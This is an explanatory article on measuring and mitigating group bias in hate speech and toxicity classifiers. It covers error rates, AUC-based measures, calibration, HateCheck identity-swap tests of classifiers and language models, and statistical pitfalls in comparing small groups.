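# How well bias mitigation in hate speech classifiers works across targeted groups

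## Hate speech classifiers, targeted groups and how errors are counted

Hate speech classifiers are programs that estimate whether a text attacks people because of the group they belong to. Definitions of hate speech differ in detail. *PersonaHate* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the United Nations definition, which covers offensive discourse about individuals or groups based on inherent characteristics such as race, religion or gender. The targeted group is the group that a hateful statement attacks, as distinct from the group its author belongs to.

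Many widely used tools detect toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make people leave a discussion. An insult to a football referee can be toxic without being hate speech. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) warns against assuming that toxicity tools also measure hate speech, although researchers often use them for that purpose. Much of the early work on bias between groups concerns toxicity classifiers.

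A classifier can mark harmless text as hateful (over-flagging) or fail to mark hateful text (under-detection). Both errors affect some groups more than others. Developers can narrow these gaps in several ways, such as rebalancing the training data or changing the rule that turns a score into a decision. An average is not enough to judge these methods, because it can improve while the protection of one group gets worse.

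### From score to decision

A classifier usually takes in one comment or post, without the surrounding conversation, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Perspective API, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores each text for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. It became the field's standard tool, but it will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a moderation model that accepts images as well as text and returns an overall yes-or-no flag, plus a flag and score for each category of harm. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard are language models that take a written policy along with the text, so whoever writes the policy also chooses the definition of hate.

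The score becomes a decision when someone picks a threshold and acts on every text above it. The Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* describes how its commenting software, Talk, used Perspective with a default threshold of 0.8. A commenter whose text scored higher got a warning and a chance to rewrite it. If the new version was still above the threshold, it stayed off the page and went to a moderator, who saw the score and accepted or rejected it.

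Raising a threshold flags fewer harmless comments but misses more hateful ones, and there is no standard setting. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test of moderation tools on reader comments in German newspapers, gives 0.7 to 0.9 as the recommended range for research with Perspective. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) gives the usual threshold as 0.6 for two open-source classifiers called Detoxify and 0.5 for a similar model. Hartmann and colleagues reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found that researchers tended to choose a threshold for each study, often without reporting it.

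Platforms use classifiers to remove comments or to queue them for review. At its peak, Perspective handled 500 million requests a day, and publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment sections. Chatbot developers use classifiers to screen both users' messages and the model's replies. OpenAI can return scores for both along with the generated text, and its guide, *Moderation*, recommends using the overall flag for a first decision and the category scores for logging, routing and human review. Language model developers also run classifiers over text collected for training and drop whatever the classifiers flag. No moderator corrects mistakes at this stage, so wrongly flagged documents are left out of the training data.

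### People who are talked about and people who speak

These classifiers can be biased against the people a text is about or the people who wrote it. Dixon and colleagues study the first kind of bias, and call a model biased when its performance depends on which group a comment discusses. An example of the second kind is a classifier that gives harmless posts in African American English higher scores. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (2024) reviews evidence of both. Researchers can usually tell which groups a comment mentions but seldom who wrote it, which is one reason Dixon and colleagues studied only content.

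The two overlap because people talk about their own groups. Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Whoever writes that sentence is probably a gay man, so a site that blocks it silences a member of the group it mentions. When a classifier misses hatred, however, the harm falls on the people under attack, not the author.

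Whether a biased score treats anyone unfairly also depends on what a site does with it. Dixon and colleagues imagine a model that scores every comment containing "gay" above the threshold. If a site removes those comments, it becomes harder to discuss topics where the word comes up naturally. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word appear sooner than others. If the site publishes reviewed comments in batches, the same bias may have no effect on authors.

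### Why a group's name raises the score

Identity terms are words that name a group, such as "Muslim" or "gay". Identity-term bias is a classifier's tendency to raise or lower its score because a text names a particular group. The bias starts with how often each term appears in toxic comments. Dixon and colleagues studied 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. They found "gay" in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. The shares were 0.8% and 0.2% for "homosexual", and 0.3% and 0.06% for "queer". "Heterosexual" and "atheist" were, if anything, slightly rarer in toxic comments than elsewhere.

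Judging by the figures for "gay", a comment containing the word was about six times as likely to be toxic as the average comment. In the researchers' test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training comments had a similar share, more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic (6 × 9.6% ≈ 58%). Training adjusts a classifier's internal weights to reduce its errors on the examples, and when harmless uses of a word are this scarce, a rule that amounts to "gay means toxic" produces few errors. The classifier could in principle use the surrounding words to separate abuse from ordinary talk, but its training data had too few examples where doing so would have reduced errors.

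The larger Civil Comments dataset shows a similar skew. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) released it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*. It contains about 1.8 million comments from the now inactive platform of the same name. Raters judged every comment for toxicity. For about 450,000 comments, they also marked which genders, sexual orientations, religions, ethnic groups or disabilities the comment mentioned, which catches phrases such as "same-sex marriage" that a word list would miss. The toxicity label is the share of raters who found the comment toxic or very toxic, and researchers commonly convert it to a yes or no using a threshold of 0.5.

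About 8% of all comments in the dataset are toxic. The share is 13.7% for comments that mention women, 15.0% for men, 21.3% for transgender people, 22.8% for heterosexual people and 28.4% for homosexual people. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019) found in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines* that 14.9% of comments that mention any identity are toxic, compared with 6.8% of those that mention none. The identity labels only record which groups a comment mentions, so the abuse in a toxic comment that mentions Muslims may be aimed at somebody else.

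In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined how strongly naming a group can affect a classifier's scores compared with the sentiment of the sentence. Negative wording is a reasonable but imperfect sign of abuse, since a sentence like "Muslims are grieving" is negative but harmless. Using a classifier trained on Civil Comments, they shifted its internal representations of random tweets towards those of short template sentences and measured the share of tweets whose toxicity score would rise. Templates of the form "They are" plus a very negative adjective raised the score for 87% of tweets on average, while neutral or positive adjectives raised it for none. When the templates named a group instead of "they", neutral adjectives, and in some cases even positive ones, raised the scores for some types of toxicity. The developers had trained this classifier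 with an objective meant to reduce bias between groups, so the result also shows that naming a group can still raise toxicity scores after mitigation.

### Why classifiers miss hatred of groups with few examples

When few training examples concern a group, the classifier tends to make the opposite error and miss hate speech against that group. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and a few dozen examples hardly affect that average. The training data also contains few of the insults and stereotypes specific to hatred of that group, and the classifier is likely to give a low score to text that resembles nothing hateful in that data.

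Datasets cover targeted groups very unevenly. Zhang and colleagues report that in HateXplain, a commonly used collection of Twitter and Gab posts labelled by targeted group, the three most frequent groups account for 44.4% of labelled instances and the ten rarest together for 2.7%. *The Unseen Targets of Hate* (2024), a systematic review of datasets, found that class, disability and age receive less attention than other identities, and that many publications do not state which targets their data contain. Models can perform very poorly on groups with few training examples. In *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (2023), models trained on a set with 21 examples in the disability category classified no disability entries correctly.

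Shah, Wang and colleagues (2021) give the most detailed figures in *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors*. They trained BERT, a language model then widely used for classification, on a large hate speech dataset and measured its accuracy separately for 15 targeted groups. Overall accuracy was 78%. It was 81% for Black people, with 1,580 training examples, and 41% for Black women, with 144. When the researchers varied the number of examples about Black people, accuracy for that group rose with the number.

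The number of training examples does not fully explain the differences in accuracy between groups. The model was 73% accurate for women, who had the most examples (1,652), and 86% accurate for South Asians, who had 274. Shah and colleagues suggest that style also matters, because hate speech against some groups shares little vocabulary with the rest of the data. Vocabulary does not fully explain the differences either, since their table shows that East Asians had exactly as many training examples as Black women and nearly the same word overlap (0.47 against 0.45), yet the model reached 74% accuracy for East Asians. Some of these differences may be noise, because a group needed only 25 test posts to be included.

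### Counting errors at a threshold

Accuracy, the share of all texts that a classifier gets right, mixes the two kinds of error. Researchers separate them with two rates:

- The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of harmless texts flagged, divided by the number of all harmless texts. An FPR of 20% for a group means that the classifier flags one in five harmless comments about it.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the number of hateful texts missed, divided by the number of all hateful texts. An FNR of 40% means that two in five hateful comments about the group get through.

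Suppose that a site receives 1,000 comments about group A and 1,000 about group B, and that the classifier makes the following errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 200 | 200 |
| Harmless comments | 800 | 800 |
| Hateful comments missed | 20 | 80 |
| Harmless comments flagged | 160 | 16 |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| FPR | 20% | 2% |
| Accuracy | 82% | 90.4% |

Accuracy is higher for B, although the classifier misses hatred of B four times as often as hatred of A. Harmless comments outnumber hateful ones by four to one, so the 144 additional false alarms for A outweigh the 60 additional misses for B. The F1 score, a common summary in this field, is also higher for B, at 0.71 compared with 0.67 for A. It combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of hateful texts found (100% minus the FNR). If the two error rates are averaged with equal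 weight, however, the result is better for A, at 15% compared with 21% for B. No summary measure can determine which group is worse off, because the harms differ. Members of A mostly lose the ability to discuss themselves freely, while members of B mostly lose protection.

Dixon and colleagues summarized such gaps as error rate equality differences. The FPR version is the sum of the absolute differences between the FPR over all comments and each group's FPR, and the FNR version is calculated the same way. Here the overall FPR is 11% and each group's FPR differs from it by 9 points, so the sum is 18 points. The overall FNR is 25%, and the sum is 30 points. A sum of zero would mean equal rates. The sums measure the size of the disparity but don't show which group is above or below the overall rate.

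Recent classifiers still show gaps of this kind. In *Why Policy Prompts Are Not Enough* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite used a written moderation policy and labelled 60.9% of the non-hateful HateXplain posts about Africans as hate speech, compared with 13.8% of those about women. The test covered only 137 posts across eight groups. Four were about Arabs, so a single error changed that group's rate by 25 percentage points.

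Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 on 7,838 texts, where it had an overall F1 score of 85.5%. Its recall, the share of hateful texts it detected, was 85.1% for religious groups and 73.0% for groups defined by sexuality. Its precision was also lower for sexuality. Of all the subgroups, straight people had the lowest F1 score, at 63.5%, so the classifier does not always perform worse for minorities.

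Differences like these can come from the group's name or from the kinds of sentences the name appears in. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) found that gaps in false positives shrank when the test sentences differed only in the group named, while gaps in missed hate speech persisted.

Many studies would not reveal such gaps. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises a review of 56 studies from 2017 to 2025, of which 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias. Studies published after 2022 were about twice as likely to do so as earlier ones.

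### Comparing scores without a threshold

Error rates apply to a single threshold, and different sites may choose different thresholds. Borkan and colleagues therefore proposed measures of how well the scores rank comments. They started with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen harmless comment scores lower than a randomly chosen hateful one. An AUC of 1.0 means that every such pair is in the right order, while random scores would give 0.5. The subgroup consists of the comments that mention a given group, and the background consists of all other comments.

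| Measure | Probability that… | A low value means that… |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | a harmless comment about the group scores lower than a hateful comment about the group | the classifier separates hate from harmless talk poorly within comments about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | a harmless comment about the group scores lower than a hateful background comment | harmless comments about the group score too high, and over-flagging is likely |
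| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | a harmless background comment scores lower than a hateful comment about the group | hateful comments about the group score too low, and under-detection is likely |

Subgroup AUC can be perfect even when a group is at a disadvantage. Borkan and colleagues simulated a classifier that adds a large amount to every score in the subgroup. The order of scores within the subgroup doesn't change, so subgroup AUC stays at 1.0, but BPSN AUC falls to 0.76. A large downward shift leaves BPSN AUC at 1.0 and lowers BNSP AUC to 0.77. An upward shift for A and a downward shift for B could produce the errors in the earlier example. A smaller shift barely changes any of the three measures, because it puts few pairs in the wrong order, but it can still change the error rates at a given threshold.

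A low AUC within a group is harder to fix, because changing the threshold doesn't improve a poor ranking. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), all eight language models tested had their best AUC on hate against either LGBTQ+ people or Christians and their worst on hate against either women or Black people. The values ranged from 0.48, about chance level, to 0.77.

Borkan and colleagues used their measures to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with the sixth, for which Jigsaw had added harmless training examples containing certain identity terms. On short artificial sentences, BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". A value of 0.43 means that harmless sentences containing "homosexual" scored higher than toxic sentences about other groups more often than not. Subgroup AUC was already 0.98 for both words in the first version,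 so that model separated toxic from harmless sentences about gay people well but scored nearly all of them too high.

The gains were narrower on real comments. Among comments shorter than 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most examples, the newer model did better for most groups, but not for Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples. Results changed little across comments of all lengths. These models are now outdated, but the comparison shows that an early mitigation mainly helped the groups and the kind of text for which its developers had supplied data.

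### Calibration

Ranking measures do not test whether a classifier's scores are accurate as probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual share of hateful texts, so about 80% of the comments scored near 0.8 should be hateful. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch. To compute it, one sorts the texts into bands of similar score, takes the gap in each band between the average score and the actual share of hateful texts, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of texts in each band. An ECE of 0.10 means that the scores are off by ten percentage points on average.

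Perspective's scores lack this property in ordinary use. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw normalised them against a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real comment section. If a score of 0.8 meant an 80% chance of toxicity in that collection (odds of 4 to 1), then by Bayes' rule it would mean a chance of about 26% among the Civil Comments, where 8% are toxic, and about 61% among comments that mention homosexual people, of which 28.4% are toxic. This calculation assumes that toxic comments have the same distribution of scores in every group, and that harmless comments do too. FPR and FNR would then be equal across groups at every threshold, but a score of 0.8 would still mean a different chance of toxicity for each group, which is one form of the conflict between fairness criteria.

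## Tests that change only the group named in a sentence

A gap in error rates between two groups can come from the classifier or from the test data. Researchers usually collect posts from a platform and sort them by targeted group, so the posts about each group differ in topic, wording and difficulty. Hateful posts about one group may mostly use slurs, which are easy to detect, while those about another may mostly use insinuation.

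Suppose a classifier misses 5% of open insults and 40% of insinuations, whoever the target is. Open insults make up 80% of the hateful test posts about group A but only 20% of those about group B. The FNR is then 12% for A and 33% for B, although the classifier would give the same answer to the same sentence about either group. An easy set of posts can also hide worse treatment of a group.

If the test posts resemble those on the platform, 33% is a fair estimate of how much hatred of B gets through. But it does not show whether the classifier misses those posts because of the group's name or because of their wording, and these problems need different remedies. Here, more training examples of insinuation would help B, but correcting the classifier's response to B's name would not. Identity-swap tests separate the two causes by changing only the group named in a sentence and comparing the classifier's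 outputs.

### From template to comparison

The researcher starts with a template, a sentence with a blank for the group's name, such as "I hate [GROUP]" or "I live with two [GROUP]". Filling the blank with each group's name produces a set of otherwise identical sentences. The researcher then labels the sentences, usually giving every version of a template the same label, so "I hate [GROUP]" is hateful and "I live with two [GROUP]" is harmless for all groups. People who did not write the sentences check these labels. The classifier then judges every version, and the researcher compares its answers within each set.

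One can count the templates on which the classifier's answer changes with the group named. This requires no correct labels, but it does not show which group is worse off. Comparing errors across groups shows this, and it also separates missed hatred on hateful templates from over-flagging on harmless ones.

*Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2018) proposes counterfactual token fairness, a measure for classifiers that return scores. It adds up the size of each change in the raw score, whether up or down, when one identity term replaces another. A total of zero means that swapping the terms does not change the score. Unlike error rates, the measure also detects changes too small to move a text across the classification threshold.

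### HateCheck and the gap for women

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built *HateCheck*, a set of such sentences that many later studies reuse. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of British, German and American organisations that deal with online hate. From this they listed 59 abilities that a classifier might need and kept 29, each with its own test. Eighteen tests contain hateful sentences, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other 11 contain harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants". They left out humour because interviewees did not agree on when a joke is hateful.

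Most of the sentences come from templates that name one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators judged each sentence. If fewer than four agreed with the intended label, Röttger and colleagues removed the sentence and all others from its template, so that no group lost more sentences than the rest. This left 3,728 sentences, of which 2,563 are hateful.

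The classifiers tested were Perspective, SiftNinja (a commercial service) and two copies of BERT, each trained on a different collection of labelled tweets. The table gives each classifier's accuracy for each group on the same 421 sentences, with only the name of the group changed.

| Targeted group | BERT, trained on about 25,000 tweets | BERT, trained on about 100,000 tweets | Perspective | SiftNinja |
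|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 34.9% | 52.3% | 80.5% | 23.0% |
| Trans people | 69.1% | 69.4% | 80.8% | 26.4% |
| Gay people | 73.9% | 74.3% | 80.8% | 25.9% |
| Black people | 69.8% | 72.2% | 80.5% | 26.6% |
| Disabled people | 71.0% | 37.1% | 79.8% | 23.0% |
| Muslims | 72.2% | 73.6% | 79.6% | 27.6% |
| Immigrants | 70.5% | 58.9% | 80.5% | 25.9% |

The BERT model with the smaller training set was wrong about twice as often on sentences about women as on the same sentences with any other group named. The other BERT model made the most errors on sentences about disabled people, followed by those about women. The two models share an architecture, so the difference probably comes from their training data.

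Perspective and SiftNinja treated the groups almost equally but were often wrong. SiftNinja marked nearly everything as harmless and was wrong roughly three-quarters of the time. Perspective correctly classified only 54% of positive statements such as "[GROUP] are great" and 4% of harmless negations such as "No [GROUP] deserves to die". A classifier that flags every group's name equally shows no gap in an identity-swap test, so evaluations need to measure error rates as well as differences between groups.

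The gap for women reappeared in a test of a language model. Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland (2024), in *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate*, asked GPT-3.5 whether each HateCheck sentence was hateful. It identified 98% of the hateful ones, but sentences about women made up 47.6% of its misses. The percentages in their table are consistent with 63 misses, 30 of them about women, which would mean an FNR of about 8% for women and 1.5% for the other groups combined. *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) used HateCheck and a related set, GPT-HateCheck, to compare four models across the same seven groups.

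### Four language models on identical templates

The wording in HateCheck as a whole is not perfectly matched across groups. Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, counted between 106 and 178 harmless cases per group. The number varies because some templates fit only certain groups. Many of these templates concern reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. Others use words such as "queer" in a sense unrelated to any group.

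For *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wenchang Wang and Yue Song therefore kept only the 421 templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups and labels the same way each time, 325 as hateful and 96 as harmless. In September 2026 they asked four language models (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash) to label each sentence and give a short reason. The models' balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on hateful and harmless texts, was between 0.953 and 0.966 on the whole of HateCheck, so all four would look reliable by that measure alone.

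Wang and Song measured each group's excess error. Let e(t, g) be 1 if the model is wrong about template t when it names group g, and 0 if it is right. Then:

Excess error of g = the average, over all templates t, of [ e(t, g) − the average of e(t, h) over the six other groups h ]

A template that the model misses only for women adds 1 to the sum for women before averaging. One missed for women and three other groups adds 1 − 3/6 = 0.5, and one missed for every group adds nothing. A template that is too hard or has a doubtful label therefore has no effect if the model gives the same result for every group. The seven groups' values add up to zero, so excess error shows how a group compares with the others, not how well the model protects it. Wang and Song calculated it separately for hateful templates (excess FNR) and harmless ones (excess FPR).

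| Model | Hateful templates on which the answer depended on the group | Excess FNR for women, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 10.5% | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 |
| DeepSeek | 6.2% | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| GLM | 2.2% | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 |
| MiniMax | 0.9% | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 |

Hy4 also missed more hatred of immigrants, with an excess FNR of 2.9 points. No other group had an excess FNR clearly above zero in any of the models. Hy4's 32 misses about women included nine sentences with altered spelling, eight that expressed strong dislike and four that contained profanity. When it missed a sentence in normal spelling, it tended to miss the misspelled version too, which suggests a stable pattern rather than random errors. The models' average reported confidence in their wrong answers did not differ systematically between groups, so sending low-confidence answers to human reviewers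 would not close the gap in FNR.

The models' reasons suggest why they missed some sentences about women. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of an individual, but described the same words as an attack on a group when the sentence named trans people. Wang and Song examined 30 templates on which Hy4 missed the sentence about women but caught it for other groups. On 22 of them, Hy4's reason for the miss was that the sentence was personal or did not target a protected group, but it cited protected status for at least one other group. They found the same contrast on 9 of 16 templates for DeepSeek and 4 of 6 for GLM.

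The stated reasons are weaker evidence than the labels, because they may not reflect the computation behind a language model's answer. Wang and Song also classified the reasons by automatic phrase matching. Their phrases for a personal reading include "toward a woman" but no equivalent for the other groups, which may exaggerate the contrast between women and those groups.

### Adding a definition

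To check whether the models were merely unsure what counts as hate speech, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex and gender identity among the protected characteristics, to the prompt and repeated the test. Excess FNR for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 in GLM. The reductions in Hy4 and DeepSeek could be due to chance, but their intervals also allow for a real improvement of up to about four points. The definition may have helped somewhat, but the gap remained.

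Adding the definition raised Hy4's excess FNR for immigrants from 2.9 to 6.7 points, well outside the range of chance. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition did not list immigrants. The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, although HateCheck itself includes immigrants under national origin. A developer who added the definition to better protect women, and tested only its effect on them, would not have noticed the harm to immigrants.

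### Over-flagging and reclaimed slurs

Gaps in over-flagging came mostly from differences in the sentences HateCheck includes for each group. Across all of HateCheck's harmless sentences, GLM had an FPR of 10.4% for Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. But 8 of its 13 false positives about Black people contained reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On the 96 shared harmless templates, the excess FPR for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

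The errors on reclaimed slurs still matter, because a site that used GLM would remove posts by Black people who use these words among themselves. Correcting the model's response to the word "Black" would not fix these errors, because the model would still need to learn to recognise reclaimed uses.

Comparing sentences that differ only in the group named would not reveal over-flagging that affects all groups alike. For example, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 sentences that quote hate speech to condemn it, with no clear difference between the groups mentioned. Such errors silence people who respond to hate speech.

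### When groups are not interchangeable

Identity-swap tests assume that the correct label stays the same when the group changes, which is not always true. Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of a post that tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. The post is still hateful if "Hispanics" replaces "Mexicans", but it makes little sense with "women", and they argue that its label changes. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* adds that a harmless mention of "black power" is more likely to become toxic if the phrase is changed to "white power". In such cases, a test that expects the same label would count a classifier's correct change of answer as an error.

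Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used GPT-2, an early language model that can estimate how likely a sentence is, to find valid swaps. They replaced the group named in each post with others from a list of 77 identity terms and kept a new version only if its estimated likelihood was at least as high as the original's. They applied this method to about two million posts from the social network Gab. In 2.9% of the posts, the original was more likely than every altered version, a sign that the post contained a stereotype about that group.

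To check the method, the researchers blanked out the term in 500 of these posts and had three annotators choose it from four options. The annotators were right 74.88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In another check, annotators saw two swapped versions of a sentence and chose the one that better preserved its meaning. Their choices matched GPT-2's ranking in 63.07% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The method is therefore better than chance but makes many doubtful choices. The annotators were also members of the research team.

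Invalid swaps also harm training when developers use swapped sentences to make classifiers less sensitive to group names. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained BERT with a penalty for scoring swapped versions of a post differently. When the penalty covered every swap of a non-hateful post, F1 was 70.0% on Gab posts and 77.6% on posts from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. When it covered only the swaps that GPT-2 accepted, F1 was 73.3% and 82.0%. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (2020), an earlier study of the same idea, found that discarding invalid swaps made scores more consistent across groups, with little change in hate speech detection.

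Filtering with GPT-2 can remove comparisons that a test needs. GPT-2 learned common stereotypes from its training text, so it tends to assign a higher probability to sentences about terrorism when they mention Muslims. The filter then rejects the versions that name other groups, leaving no comparison to test for a kind of prejudice that matters a great deal to Muslims.

Differences in meaning may also explain some of the 8.3-point gap for women, but hardly all of it. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to one person, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat against "that woman" is therefore easier to read as a personal quarrel, which is how GLM treated it. But HateCheck's annotators accepted the hateful label for these sentences, and this explanation does not fit "Women are just so sickening", which Hy4 also missed.

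Researchers can also have a language model rewrite a sentence to suit the new group. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used a prompt that asked for changes to other words too, as long as the sentence stayed equally toxic and made sense. The resulting versions may sound more natural, but they differ in more than the group named.

### What templates leave out

A template that suits every group has to be generic. HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and have no surrounding conversation. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that the tests do not cover hatred specific to one group, such as misogynistic stereotypes, or abuse of people who belong to several groups at once, such as Black women. Although a failed test reveals a weakness, a classifier that passes may still miss much of the hatred that a group receives.

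Some systems now make almost no errors on HateCheck. Willats and colleagues found in 2025 that the hate categories of OpenAI's moderation model caught all 2,563 hateful cases and wrongly flagged 23 of the 1,165 harmless ones. HateCheck's sentences have been public since 2020, so developers may have trained some newer systems on them.

Willats and colleagues then filled the templates with three new groups. The F1 score of OpenAI's hate categories was 0.996 on the original suite, 0.994 for homeless people, 0.894 for Trump voters and 0.873 for furries, a subculture of people who identify with animal characters. Perspective's identity attack score dropped much further, from an F1 of 0.851 to 0.143 across the three groups. These results don't separate bias from policy. Most definitions of hate speech do not protect voters or furries, so a service that allows insults against them may be following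 its own rules.

Templates don't always carry over to other languages either. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) covers ten languages but omits reclaimed slurs and words that are slurs in only one of their senses, because most of the languages have no direct equivalents. Reclaimed slurs account for most of GLM's false positives about Black people.

Results also depend on exact wording. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, took five toxicity templates based on those of Dixon and colleagues and reworded them in 43 ways that kept the meaning, such as replacing "is" with "can be described as". They ran a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments on the original and reworded versions and summed the differences in FPR and FNR across groups. With the rewording, the FPR sum fell by 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, while the FNR sum rose by 127%,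 from 1.22 to 2.77. One of the five templates supplied about 95% of the original sentences, so its wording largely determined the result. HateCheck is less vulnerable to this problem because it uses hundreds of templates.

Changing a group's name also changes the wording, and language models can react to any change of wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers, a difference that chance could easily explain. They recommend comparing every swap with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the words. With this approach, they still found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from their biographies.

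Wang and Song did not include such a baseline, so the variation in Hy4's answers on 10.5% of hateful templates may partly reflect general instability. This is less of a problem for excess error, because random changes should produce misses about equally for all groups, and Hy4's excess misses were concentrated on women.

### Sampling error

A controlled test still gives only an estimate, because another set of sentences would produce a different error rate. For an error rate p measured on n examples, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), so halving the margin takes four times as many examples. An FNR of 20% measured on 50 hateful examples has a margin of about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. With 1,000 examples, the margin is about 2.5 points.

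Comparisons between groups are even less certain. If two groups have 50 examples each and an FNR of about 20%, the difference between their rates has a margin of error of about 16 points. An accuracy of 78% has about the same margin for a group with 25 test posts, the minimum in the comparison by Shah and colleagues.

Identity-swap tests need fewer examples because a sentence that is hard to classify for one group is usually hard for the others, so the difficulty cancels out when the groups are compared. With 325 hateful templates, Hy4's excess false negative rate for women had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. This margin accounts for chance in the choice of templates, but not for any differences between the templates and what people really post.

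Wang and Song made 56 comparisons, covering seven groups, four models and two kinds of error. Even if there were no real differences, about three of the 56 intervals would exclude zero by chance. GLM's excess FPR for Black people could be one of these, since its interval starts at 0.2. Hy4's excess FNR for women is too far from zero for chance to be a plausible explanation.

### Why many small groups exaggerate the gap

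Studies often summarise fairness as the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates. With many small groups, some will have extreme rates by chance. If the true FNR were 20% for every group, the measured gap would on average be about as large as the table shows.

| Number of groups | Gap with 50 hateful examples per group | Gap with 1,000 hateful examples per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 1.4 points |
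| 7 | 15 points | 3.4 points |
| 20 | 21 points | 4.7 points |

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found that this affects more than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. They simulated 5,000 people divided into 5 to 150 groups and calculated six summaries of the differences between groups. All six were too high on average, even when every group had the same true performance. A benchmark with 20 groups will therefore tend to show more bias than one with seven, even if the classifier is the same. A mitigation method can also appear to narrow the gap because its developers used more test examples after mitigation than before.

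Lum and colleagues suggest using the variance of the error rates across groups, because the part due to chance is easy to estimate and subtract:

Corrected variance = observed variance − the average of p(1 − p)/n over the groups

Suppose seven groups each have 50 hateful examples and an FNR of around 20%, and the standard deviation between groups is 7 points. The observed variance is 49, chance accounts for about 32, and the remaining 17 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 4 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the estimate is zero.

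The bootstrap, a common way to calculate a confidence interval for this variance, draws many new samples from the test data and repeats the calculation on each. This resampling adds chance variation a second time. In simulations where all groups had the same true performance, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals never contained the correct value, zero. When Lum and colleagues also subtracted the variation from resampling, the intervals contained zero more than 99% of the time.

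The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model on US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The share of high earners it correctly identified seemed to differ by race and by age, but after the correction the data no longer ruled out equal rates. Some researchers avoid the problem by dropping small groups, but the evaluation then leaves out the people about whom the least is known.

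Most studies of hate speech detection do not report enough for readers to judge such differences. In the review that Vergani summarises, only 20 of the 56 studies fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias, and only 17 fully addressed implicit hate, which generic templates capture poorly.

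## Differences between groups in commercial and language-model moderation

Most companies that sell moderation as a service do not disclose their models or training data, so outsiders cannot inspect them for the cause of a bias. Outsiders can still audit a service by sending it texts and analysing its output.

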